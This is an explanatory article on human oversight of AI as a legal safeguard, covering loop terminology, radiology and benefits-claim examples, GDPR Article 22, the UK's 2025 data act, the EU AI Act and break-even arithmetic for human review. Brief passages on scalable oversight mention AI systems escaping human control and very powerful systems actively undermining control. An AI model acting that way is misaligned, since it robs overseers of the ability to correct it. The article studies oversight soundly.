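# Human oversight of AI as a regulatory safeguard: who monitors and restricts AI systems, and how well it works

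## What human oversight of AI means

Human oversight of AI means monitoring an AI system in use and correcting, overriding or stopping it when it goes wrong. Lawmakers rely on it as a safeguard. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires it for AI in sensitive uses such as hiring and credit, and in safety-regulated products such as medical devices. The term can also cover the regulators, auditors and courts that monitor the organisations behind these systems. Much of the vocabulary is older than modern AI, and people use it loosely. Two hospitals could both advertise "a human in the loop" and mean very different things.

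### In, on and out of the loop

Some hospitals use AI to look for bleeding in the brain. Software analyses a CT scan of the patient's head, which is a stack of X-ray cross-sections, before any doctor sees it. If the software finds signs of a bleed, it moves the scan up the radiologist's list. Hospitals use it to detect bleeds faster. The review *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* cites one deployment in which the median detection time fell from 512 minutes to 19. The radiologist still reads every scan. Under the US rule that defines such triage software (reproduced by FindLaw), the software alerts clinicians but does not remove any case from the reading queue.

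The software could also draft the report. With a human in the loop, the draft takes effect only after the radiologist approves it. According to *Clinical AI in Radiology*, this is the usual form in practice, with radiologists reviewing and editing the output before it enters the official patient record. With a human on the loop, the draft enters the record automatically after, say, fifteen minutes unless the radiologist stops or changes it, so a draft nobody has read still gets filed. With a human out of the loop, the software files the report and nobody is in a position to stop it.

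That last arrangement already has regulatory approval in Europe, though for images of the chest rather than the head. In *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) describe software from Oxipit that has a CE mark, the European certification for medical devices, for reporting X-rays with no abnormality entirely on its own. This is illegal in the United Kingdom, where a human must be the final signatory. Nash and colleagues suggest that if the UK ever allowed it, radiologists could still read a random selection of the X-rays that the software had called normal. Such an audit might change how a hospital uses the software in future, but it would come too late to stop a wrong report that had already gone out.

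The quickest way to tell the arrangements apart is to ask what happens when the person does nothing. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call the human in the loop a gate and the human on the loop a switch. The process cannot continue until the person in the loop acts, but it continues unless the person on the loop intervenes. They point out that a well-known scale of automation levels treats the move from "acts if the human approves" to "acts unless the human vetoes in time" as just one more step, even though it changes the kind of role the person has.

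The labels apply to functions, so a single machine can have several labels. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, give the example of a self-driving car that drives itself to a destination a person chose. The head-scan software is similar. The radiologist is in the loop for the diagnosis but at best on the loop for the order of the reading list, which the software changes without anyone's approval. This matters to a patient whose bleed the software misses, because the radiologist still reads the scan properly but doesn't get to it early.

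An arrangement can also be classed as one type of oversight but work as another in practice. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), an early and influential report on autonomous weapons, sorted weapons into the same three groups, but added that some weapons with a human on the loop are effectively out-of-the-loop weapons because the supervision is so limited. It quoted the robotics writer Peter Singer on an American system that shoots down incoming rockets, whose operator has half a second to override it. A radiologist with a ten-second veto over a head scan would be in much the same position. An approval requirement can fail too, since a radiologist who clicks "approve" on every draft without opening the images is in the loop by any causal test but is only rubber-stamping.

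In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) would drop the "in the loop" metaphor for deployed decision systems. They point out that a colleague who is kept "in the loop" receives information and usually need not act, while an engineer's control loop carries instructions back to the machine. A company can blur the two meanings and claim human control when a person is only being kept informed. Their complaint is fair, and they suggest asking more specific questions, such as whether the machine makes its suggestion before or after the person has formed a view, and whether it acts unless someone halts it.

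Part of the confusion arises because "human in the loop" has different meanings in the three fields to which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase. In aviation, the human is a user who must prevent harm; in weapons, a person who authorises consequential actions; and in machine learning, someone whose feedback or labels help to train the model. Wilson and colleagues concede that the machine-learning sense does involve a loop, but labelling training data gives nobody control over the finished system. The terms entered European AI policy through the European Commission's 2019 ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, which listed human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop beside a broader "human-in-command" approach, in which people also decide whether and when to use the system.

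### Oversight judged by the harm it prevents

A person's position in the process does not show whether they are effective there. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a definition that tries to cover this. It defines oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law calls for it. The definition came out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany.

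"Deliberate" means that someone has been assigned the job and trained to do it. A nurse who happens to notice an odd report helps the patient, but the hospital cannot count on it. Often, different people watch different things. Monitoring means comparing what the system does with a benchmark, such as an error threshold or a professional norm. It can fail because the relevant information never reaches the overseer, or because the overseer misses or misreads it. Intervening ranges from correcting one output to retraining the whole system, and it requires authority, skill and a remedy that is available at that moment.

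The demanding part of the definition is effectiveness, which Gaube and colleagues measure by how far oversight makes harm less likely or less severe. A hospital would need to show fewer missed bleeds, or less damage from those it missed; a rota with a radiologist's name on every shift would not be enough. The definition doesn't specify how much reduction is "sufficient". Baum and Laux, who also co-wrote *Keeping an Eye on AI*, have the same gap in their own definition and admit that there is no ground truth for "safe enough".

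Gaube and colleagues' framework separates the task layer, where people and software do the job, from the oversight layer, where people check how the job is going. In one of the framework's examples, on head scans, the task layer contains the software that highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of haemorrhage, the radiologist or emergency doctor who uses it, and the hospital's protocols. In the oversight layer, a senior radiologist audits decisions and a clinical safety officer watches for drift, the gradual loss of accuracy that can occur when patients or equipment change.

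They then divide the oversight layer by what the overseer is in a position to see and change:

| Layer | What the overseer does | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Halts, changes or overrides single outputs before they do harm | A radiologist corrects the AI-generated report on one patient |
| Systemic | Looks at many cases together and changes the system or the way people use it | A developer finds that accuracy has drifted and retrains the model |
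| Compliance | Enforces regulations and contracts | A compliance officer uses patient reports to order retraining |

The layers depend on one another. Suppose the software misses a small bleed, and the radiologist spots it, rewrites the report and flags the error. The hospital can learn little from one error, but the safety officer, who sees the flags from every shift, may find that the misses cluster in one group of patients. A governance committee can then bar the software's use in that group, and the clinical lead can tell the vendor. If the radiologist had fixed the report without flagging the error, the next patient would have run the same risk.

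In this story the radiologist both uses the software and oversees it. Gaube and colleagues accept that, since their layers describe roles and one person can fill several. Baum and Laux accept it more warily. They think approving outputs does not in itself make someone an overseer, because a person who must act for the process to run is part of it, and oversight requires some distance from the process. Where no second person is available, they want the hospital to treat the double role as a design problem, for instance by having someone independent review the pattern of decisions later.

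Gaube and colleagues name three aims for the overseer, in rising order of difficulty. The first is handover, in which a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. For example, if the software returns no result on a blurred scan, the radiologist reads it unaided. The second is error detection, which is harder because the system gives no warning. If the software reports no problem on a scan that contains a bleed, the radiologist has to find the mistake despite automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or the absence of an alert, with less checking than the case deserves. The third is synergy, in which the radiologist overrules the software when it is wrong and leaves it alone when it is right, so that the pair does better than either would alone. Unlike the other two aims, synergy also takes into account the risk that the overseer does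 harm by "correcting" a report that was right.

### Monitoring, restriction and accountability

Oversight bundles together functions that need different powers, and an arrangement can be strong in one and have nothing of another.

*Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting AI systems that escape human control, describes monitoring as building a continuous picture of what systems are doing, identifying departures from authorised behaviour and sharing that picture before the situation becomes irreversible. It proposes an international body to do this, with no regulatory role. In the hospital, monitoring means keeping the log that shows the software is missing bleeds.

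Restriction means preventing or stopping, and it can happen long before anything goes wrong. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) recommends that, for safety-critical work, people first limit where, when and how anyone may use AI, and only then add a human in the loop for the remaining uses. Setting limits in advance is sometimes the only control a person can have. Baum and Laux give the example of automatic emergency braking, which acts too fast for a driver to correct, though a person can adjust its sensitivity beforehand. The hospital restricts its software both when it limits its use to adult patients and when it switches the software off.

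Accountability means having to answer for one's conduct afterwards. *Unraveling the Nuances of AI Accountability* (2024) uses the standard definition from the political scientist Mark Bovens, which describes a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Kun (2025) argues in *Can AI be Accountable?* that there is no accountability without sanctions. Kun sees the purpose of accountability as mostly to improve future conduct, since actors who expect to answer for what they do have a reason to do it better.

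*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes being answerable, which means owing an explanation, from being to blame, which follows only if the explanation fails. A radiologist who missed a bleed could avoid blame by justifying the reading, for instance by showing that any competent colleague would have read the scan the same way. The radiologist could also avoid blame by admitting the mistake and offering an excuse, such as a display fault that hid part of the image.

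A hospital can log every bleed its AI software misses without giving anyone the authority to withdraw the software. It can also withdraw the software the same afternoon it misses a bleed, without explaining why to any of the patients' families.

### Overseeing a system and overseeing its maker

The radiologist oversees a system, but someone also has to oversee the company that built it and the hospital that bought it, which EU law calls the provider and the deployer. This is institutional oversight, and it involves the same functions on a larger scale. A regulator can inspect a provider's test records, refuse to let a product onto the market, and impose a fine after an accident. Others do this too, and Kun's examples of forums include managers who review their developers' work, citizens who vote on politicians' AI policies, and stakeholder groups that commission audits and publish the results.

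Individual overseers and institutions have different information. A radiologist sees the patient's scan but usually doesn't know how the software performed at other hospitals, while a regulator may have test results from all those hospitals but will never look at the scan. The hospital's compliance officer falls between the two, working for the deployer but enforcing rules that outsiders wrote. Institutions also lack information they need. *Signals in the Noise* points out that, for the most advanced systems, the bodies with a mandate to oversee often lack the means to detect trouble, while the companies with the most revealing data have no obligation to share it and don't always have an incentive to.

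Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that the usual picture of one person overseeing one machine omits most of what makes oversight work. A professional's judgment also depends on arguments with colleagues, contact with the developers and dealings with the people affected by the decisions. A radiologist who stops asking a colleague for a second opinion because the software's output sounds certain oversees it less well, even though neither the software nor the job description has changed.

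### What the overseer has to judge

The head-scan software is narrow AI, built for one kind of task. Its overseer has to judge whether an output is right for the case, which their own training normally prepares them to do.

General-purpose AI, such as a large language model, can do many kinds of task, including some that nobody has tested, so its overseer has to judge whether the system is fit for a particular use as well as whether its answer is right. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* (2026) shows how this disrupts existing practice in radiology, because US device approval developed around locked, task-specific software, while a language model's output can change with the wording of a prompt, without any retraining. When the model works as an AI agent, taking a series of actions to complete a task, the overseer must also judge whether each step stays within what the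 user authorised. The overseer may have no special preparation for this. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) predicts that the supervision of agents will spread to less critical tasks and to a wider range of people.

Superintelligent AI would outperform the best human experts at virtually all tasks, so its overseers would have to judge work that no person could have produced and perhaps none could understand. Researchers call the underlying problem scalable oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes a definition from Bowman and colleagues under which the problem begins well before superintelligence, as soon as a system may be better than its supervisors at most of the skills needed for a given task.

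Scharre and Horowitz stress that a machine's intelligence is independent of its relationship to a human controller. A thermostat runs all day without supervision, while a hospital could require a radiologist to sign every report from a system that reads scans far better than any radiologist. The reports would need that signature however little the radiologist could check. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) warns that very powerful systems may also actively undermine attempts to control them. An overseer of such a system would have to judge whether the evidence on the screen is genuine before judging the work itself.

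## What the law requires of the human overseer

Laws on automated decisions usually include a role for a person, but that role varies widely. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) sorts 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other official documents from around the world by the human role each prescribes. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. Fourteen emphasise discretion, the official's freedom to depart from the algorithm's recommendation. Seven require human input to be "meaningful".

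Green ranks these forms from least to most stringent, but the stricter forms tend to have less legal force. All twenty documents in the "solely" group are legislation, proposed or passed, while five of the seven that require "meaningful" input are only guidance. Ten of the fourteen documents in the discretion group are manuals, policies and court rulings about risk-scoring tools in American criminal justice and child welfare.

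Read literally, a restriction on "solely" automated decisions is easy to avoid, because an organisation only has to add someone who signs off. A requirement to use discretion is stricter, since the person must be free to disagree, but it offers little guidance on when to do so. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, software that scores a defendant's risk of rearrest, as long as they used their own discretion in sentencing. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because there is no reason to consult a score that may not change any sentence, and the score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences.

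### Article 22 of the GDPR

The best-known law of the "solely" type is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree, as the refusal of a loan or a job does. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Safeguards are still required in these cases. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give their side, and contest the decision.

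*Humans in the lead* (2026), guidance from LOTI, a London public-sector technology body, and the law firm Shoosmiths, distinguishes human review that determines whether a decision is "solely automated" from human review as a compliance duty. The first role creates an awkward incentive. If a lender has a clerk sign off on the software's decisions, those decisions may fall outside Article 22 and the rights it gives applicants. Someone turned down by a clerk who rubber-stamps the software's decision could therefore end up with fewer formal rights than someone turned down by the software directly.

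In 2018 guidance quoted by Green, the Article 29 Working Party, a body of European data protection authorities, said oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The UK regulator likewise wrote that a decision still falls under Article 22 even if a human has "rubber-stamped" it.

The EU Court of Justice closed a different gap in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21). A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method in broad terms, withheld the details as a trade secret, and argued that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to offer a contract. Otherwise the applicant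 could not get an explanation from anyone, since the agency would deny having made a decision and the lender would not know how the score was calculated. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not the person invokes it.

Rijo (2026) reports in *Explaining automated decision-making* that automated decisions under Article 22 led to an €825 million fine on Uber. In *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp*, Hennis (2026) concludes from the case that Article 22 doesn't follow the AI Act's division between provider and deployer, because Uber built its own system and still owed meaningful human involvement. The SCHUFA case also supports that reading, because the duty there applied to a company that had no contract to offer the applicant.

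### The UK rules since February 2026

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but on 5 February 2026, section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with four new articles.

Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The word "meaningful" had previously appeared mostly in guidance, and the statute barely explains it. It requires only that anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which means automated analysis or prediction of characteristics such as a person's behaviour, health or finances.

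Article 22B still bans fully automated significant decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, unless the person explicitly consents or the decision meets a public-interest condition. It also bars organisations from fully automating significant decisions when their legal basis for using the data is a "recognised legitimate interest", one of a set of purposes approved in advance. Organisations may fully automate other significant decisions if, as Article 22C requires, they tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards".

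This weakens the incentive to employ someone who merely approves the software's output. A UK lender that wants to automate can usually do so openly if it provides those four safeguards. The incentive is still strong where the software uses health data, because there human involvement that counts as "meaningful" may make the decision lawful.

Article 22D lets ministers declare by regulation that human involvement in certain kinds of case does or does not count as meaningful. The Act sets a much looser test for the intelligence services. Their decisions are "entirely automated" only if no human has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the result, so a decision falls outside that definition if an officer could step in, even if none ever does. The stricter test of meaningful human involvement applies to police forces, but only for decisions that go against the person. Police forces may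 also withhold the safeguards for reasons such as national security, provided that they reconsider the decision with meaningful human involvement as soon as reasonably practicable.

For everyone else, the most detailed account of the standard comes from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making, sets out five criteria. The human should:

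- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence that outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision

The list is not exhaustive, and the human should apply it to every decision. Ad hoc spot checks are not enough because the unchecked decisions have had no human involvement. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count as meaningful involvement. In the ICO's example, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late. An HR manager who reviews the attendance data and then decides to issue a warning is meaningfully involved. The ICO published this draft in March 2026, and its *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the ICO's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming in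 November.

In March 2026 the ICO also reported on its work with more than 30 employers that use automated recruitment tools, which A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations* summarises. Many of the employers called their tools decision support, but according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*, the regulator's evidence suggested that there was often no meaningful human involvement and that the tools were in effect making the decisions.

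In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of MPs and peers, called for an AI Bill and a new regulator in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). It complained that technology companies have too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) quotes the committee's view that the "mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough". The committee wants the reviewer to have enough information and independence to form an objective view, not one simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer also needs permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available. None of this is law, and the government had two months to respond to the committee's 20 recommendations, as Rijo (2026) notes in *UK government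 faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*.

### Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act

Adding a human can take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR. The AI Act, by contrast, requires human oversight of a high-risk system even if a person already makes the final decision.

Article 14 is addressed to the provider, which must design the system so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. The provider can build the necessary measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out, and they must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The fourth paragraph lists what the overseer must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

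| Clause | The overseer must be able to | Example: a recruiter whose software ranks applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 14(4)(a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Knows that the software handles career breaks badly, and notices if it starts rejecting everyone from one college |
| 14(4)(b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Remembers that a high ranking can make a weak application look better |
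| 14(4)(c) | Interpret the output correctly | Knows whether a score of 82 is a probability or a position among the applicants |
| 14(4)(d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Interviews someone the software rejected |
| 14(4)(e) | Intervene, or stop the system safely | Halts the ranking partway through a recruitment round |

Schwemer and Koivisto, in Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025), object that the article presumes "almost superhuman capacities" in a person who may not fully understand the system. This fairly describes the list as a whole, but some clauses demand little. Clause (b) requires awareness of automation bias, and a recruiter can be aware of the bias and still give in to it. Green cites research in which the bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the system.

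Article 14 sets a minimum number of overseers only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for police, border, migration and asylum work.

Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. In many workplaces this will be an existing employee. McClune (2026) writes in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop* that the human in the loop is "probably you". The deployer must also monitor the system, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and tell workers before it uses a high-risk system on them. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk to health,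 safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. In the table's recruiter example, the employer has the duty to act even if the recruiter is the one who notices the problem.

### When the AI Act's duties start

No authority can enforce Article 14 or Article 26 yet. The high-risk rules were due to start applying in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety legislation. The recruiter's software falls under the earlier date, and the head-scan software, as a medical device, would normally fall under the later one. The regulation attributes the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. *Digital Omnibus on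 AI*, an independent guide to the regulation, lists eleven changes to the Act, none of which rewrites Article 14 or 26.

Many systems will be exempt for longer. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the listed-use rules will apply to a system already on the market only if someone substantially modifies it after the December 2027 date. The regulation applies this exemption to a whole type and model, so a company that sells the first copy of its hiring software in November 2027 can still sell identical copies in 2029 without meeting Article 14. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030.

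Until then, someone rejected by a hiring algorithm in the EU has to rely mainly on other law, including Article 22. Some of the AI Act already applies, including its bans on certain practices and a general duty on AI literacy. The 2026 regulation softened that duty, so providers and deployers now have to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy rather than ensure a sufficient level of it.

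### American and other national rules

Green found that the GDPR's approach had spread well beyond Europe. Kenya and South Africa, for example, prohibit solely automated decisions by default, and South Africa's provision took effect in 2020. Canada's directive on automated decisions goes further for federal agencies. The 2021 version that Green quotes requires a human to make the final decision wherever the impact is likely to be high or very high.

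Washington State passed a law in 2020 that allows public agencies to use facial recognition for high-impact decisions only if those decisions are "subject to meaningful human review". Green counts it among the documents that link meaningful review to the reviewer's competence and authority to override.

California's newest rule, SB 947, will apply from 1 July 2027. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026. Employers will not be allowed to rely solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone, and if they rely primarily on one, a human must first corroborate its output. SmarterArticles compares this with Amazon's position in an earlier dispute. In 2018 a lawyer for the company wrote that its productivity system generated warnings and terminations "without input from supervisors", while Amazon maintained that supervisors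 could override the process. Under SB 947, a power to override that supervisors never use will not be enough. But a manager who corroborates a low productivity score by looking at the productivity data behind it may repeat the system's mistake, for instance if the system logged time lost to a broken scanner as idle time.

### Three hard cases for "meaningful"

Suppose a clerk signs 300 automated decisions on benefit claims in a seven-and-a-half-hour day with no breaks, which leaves 90 seconds for each. No rule discussed here sets a minimum time. That might be long enough to check an attendance record, but it seems too short to weigh the medical evidence in a disability claim, so decisions on disability claims would probably count as solely automated under the ICO's draft criteria.

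A regulator might look at how often the clerk disagrees with the software. Green notes that European and UK guidance treats very frequent agreement as a sign that decisions are effectively automated. This is a poor test on its own. If the software is right 99% of the time, a perfect clerk would overrule it about three times a day, but a clerk who overruled three claims at random would have the same rate of disagreement.

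The clerk's employer could instead have 20 of the claims checked properly and let the other 280 through. That might catch more errors than glancing at all 300, but under the ICO's draft the decisions on the 280 are solely automated, however well the 20 are checked. If those decisions draw on health data, the employer needs explicit consent or must meet another of the Article 22B conditions.

The second case is a bank that always follows an outside credit score. Under the SCHUFA ruling, the bank's loan officer makes little difference, because the agency has already made an automated decision by producing a score that the bank draws on "strongly". It is harder to tell whether the ruling covers a bank that usually follows the score but sometimes looks at the applicant's savings, because "strongly" isn't defined as a percentage. The ruling came after Brexit and doesn't bind UK courts, though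 Article 22A's instruction to consider profiling would count against a bank whose staff add nothing to the score.

In the third case, a reviewer has formal authority to override the software but gets a worse appraisal for doing so. Crick argues that an override gives little assurance if the organisation discourages people from using it. Article 26 suggests the same, since it requires "support" as well as authority. The arrangement would still meet the looser test for the intelligence services, because the reviewer has the opportunity to override the software.

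Penalties can also be subtle. Green mentions agencies that require a written justification and a supervisor's approval for every override. That may prevent careless overrides, but a busy reviewer has a reason to agree with the system if disagreeing takes much more work. An agency could remove the imbalance by requiring a short reason whether the reviewer agrees or disagrees.

### Whether the standard can be measured

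Green objects that none of the surveyed policies defines "meaningful" precisely or provides a standard for telling whether an arrangement meets it. The policies do suggest three components. The reviewer must be able to disagree with the algorithm, must understand it, and must consider all relevant information without depending on its recommendation. An inspector can check the reviewer's authority and training from documents, but the last component depends on how the reviewer reasons.

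One reply, which Green partly concedes, is that many legal standards depend on context. "Reasonable care" has no numerical threshold either, and courts have defined it case by case. But the analogy is limited, because courts could rely on a steady supply of accidents whose victims knew they had been hurt. Crick points out that people may not know that AI materially influenced a decision about them, and someone who doesn't know is unlikely to sue.

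Organisations can test oversight before they rely on it. A benefits agency could give its reviewers old claims with errors inserted, at the workload it plans to impose, and count how many errors they catch. Green wants agencies to produce this kind of evidence before they adopt an algorithm, and Crick also argues that claims of meaningful oversight need evidence. Such a test would reveal poor oversight by a clerk who has 90 seconds per claim. It would probably also do so for a reviewer who fears a bad appraisal, if the agency kept its appraisal system in place during the test.

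Neither the ICO's draft criteria nor Article 14 sets a pass mark, so somebody would still have to choose one. The European standards bodies could set it in their overdue technical standards. In the UK, ministers could use Article 22D to rule out arrangements that fail, but they could also use it to declare that a quick signature counts as meaningful human involvement, if both Houses of Parliament approved.

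## When a human check reduces harm and when it adds errors

A person who checks an AI system's output can correct its mistakes, but can also replace a correct output with a wrong one. The check reduces harm if the mistakes it corrects would have done more total harm than the mistakes it adds. A person who improves the results of a mediocre system may worsen those of a better one.

### What an overseer needs

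Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that overseers are effective only if they have the power to influence the system or its effects, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role.

An overseer has no causal power if the stop button is broken or managers ignore the overseer's objections by default. A working button still counts as a real option, even if pressing it would halt an entire production line and the overseer is reluctant to do so. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes a drone-oversight experiment in which participants without a meaningful choice saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the drone's crash than those who had one. They also felt less knowledgeable, so taking away an overseer's power may weaken their understanding of the situation, or at least their confidence in it.

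An overseer who has all the documents can still fail to understand the case. A judge who sees a high risk score before reading the defendant's file tends to notice the facts that fit the score, an effect called anchoring. Sterz and colleagues suggest showing the score only after the judge has formed a view.

Their example of lost self-control is a person who monitors a fleet of driverless vehicles. The job is so uneventful that anyone's mind would wander, regardless of their authority or training.

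An overseer's intentions most obviously undermine a human check when they are malicious, as when a racist marks down applicants of colour whom a university's admissions software had ranked highly. A well-meaning overseer can also have the wrong motives. An HR manager whose job is to invite only the best candidates has a reason to leave unfair rankings alone if correcting them means inviting people who look weaker on paper. Pay also matters. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) found that people with no incentive to verify an AI's recommendations tend to accept them, even where their own judgment would have been more accurate.

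Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much knowledge or power is "sufficient", because that varies with the context. Their account therefore allows for an overseer who is honest, alert and well informed but still makes things worse by overruling too many correct outputs.

### The break-even point

Suppose that software refuses 1,000 benefit claims and a clerk reviews every refusal. Let *e* be the share of refusals that are wrong, *h* the share of those wrong refusals that the clerk catches, and *f* the share of correct refusals that the clerk wrongly overrules. *L* is the loss from an uncorrected error, which leaves an eligible person without money. *C* is the loss from a wrongful override, which pays someone who isn't eligible. On average, reviewing one refusal prevents a loss of *e·h·L* and causes a loss of *(1 − e)·f·C*. Leaving aside the clerk's time, review therefore pays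 when

*e·h·L > (1 − e)·f·C*

Suppose the software gets 5% of 1,000 decisions wrong, and the clerk catches 40% of those errors but wrongly overrules 5% of the correct refusals. (These rates are only illustrative; researchers have measured real catch rates in several fields.) The clerk corrects 20 of the software's 50 errors but also overrules 47.5 of the 950 correct refusals, so the number of wrong decisions rises from 50 to 77.5. If the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, the clerk reduces harm only if the wrongful-override rate is below about 2.1%.

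If leaving an eligible person without money is 20 times as bad as paying someone who isn't eligible, the loss without review is 50 × 20 = 1,000, in units of *C*. With review, it is 30 × 20 + 47.5 = 647.5. The clerk makes the same mistakes as before, but review now cuts the loss by about a third. At these error rates, review reduces the loss whenever *L* is more than about 2.4 times *C*.

Whether the clerk's check is worthwhile therefore depends heavily on whose losses are counted. An agency that looked only at its own budget might treat a wrongful refusal as a saving and see no reason to employ the clerk.

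The clerk's time also costs money. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) includes this cost in a similar rule. Review lowers the expected loss only if the output's probability of being correct is below 1 − *r* − *c/L*, where *r* is the chance that it is still wrong after review and *c* is the cost of the review. If a check costs 1% of *L* and leaves 4% of outputs wrong, it is worthwhile only for outputs less than 95% likely to be correct. In the benefits example, review reduces the loss by 352.5*C* over 1,000 claims, so each check must cost less than about 0.35*C*. If a wrongful payment costs £100, the clerk's time must cost less than about £35 per claim.

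An agency could use such a rule to send the clerk only the doubtful cases. But this works only if the software's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy, because nobody would check the errors it made confidently.

The clerk can catch more errors just by being more suspicious, but will then also overrule more correct refusals. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, give a numerical example in which an organisation loses its automated checker and has to rely on out-of-practice staff. Accepting a false-alarm rate of 20% instead of 5% raises the share of errors they detect from 21.5% to 50.6%. If the benefits clerk made the same change, the loss would fall from 832.5 to 684 when *L* is 20 times *C*. But the number of wrong decisions would rise from about 87 to about 215, so the change would do more harm than good if the two kinds of mistake were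 equally bad.

A person can improve on a system that is more accurate than they are, but only if they are selective about when they overrule it. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* describes a hypothetical tool called DocBot that diagnoses 90% of patients correctly, overseen by doctors who would get 80% right on their own. A doctor who overrules DocBot every time they disagree ends up with their own diagnosis for every patient, so accuracy falls to 80%. The doctor can do better than DocBot only by overruling it mainly when the doctor is more likely to be right, and those cases are hard to identify.

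### Why a more accurate system is harder to oversee

Suppose the benefits agency buys better software but keeps the same clerk, who still catches 40% of errors and wrongly overrules 5% of correct refusals. An uncorrected error is still 20 times as bad as a wrongful override.

| Software's error rate | Loss without review | Loss with review |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,000 | 647.5 |
| 1% | 200 | 169.5 |
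| 0.5% | 100 | 109.75 |

Review stops being a net benefit once the error rate falls to about 0.6%. At that point, the clerk has few errors to catch and slightly more correct refusals than before that they could overturn by mistake.

The better software is still an improvement, since a loss of 100 without review is far below 647.5 with review. This can change if the agency also handles more cases. In an example from *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a review agency makes half as many errors per application as before, but AI helps developers submit three times as many applications. As a result, the agency grants 50% more harmful approvals.

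The table also assumes that the clerk's catch rate stays the same as errors become rarer, which is probably too optimistic. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. When the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, people missed 30% of targets, up from 7%. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that trained radiologists and airport screeners also miss more targets when targets are rare.

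Psychologists distinguish sensitivity, which is how well someone can tell a target from everything else, from the criterion, which is how much evidence they want before they say a target is there. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes a consistent finding that rare targets mostly change the criterion rather than sensitivity. People who expect to find nothing demand more evidence before they object, so they miss more targets and usually raise fewer false alarms. This is reasonable if the two mistakes are equally bad, but dangerous if a miss is 20 times worse.

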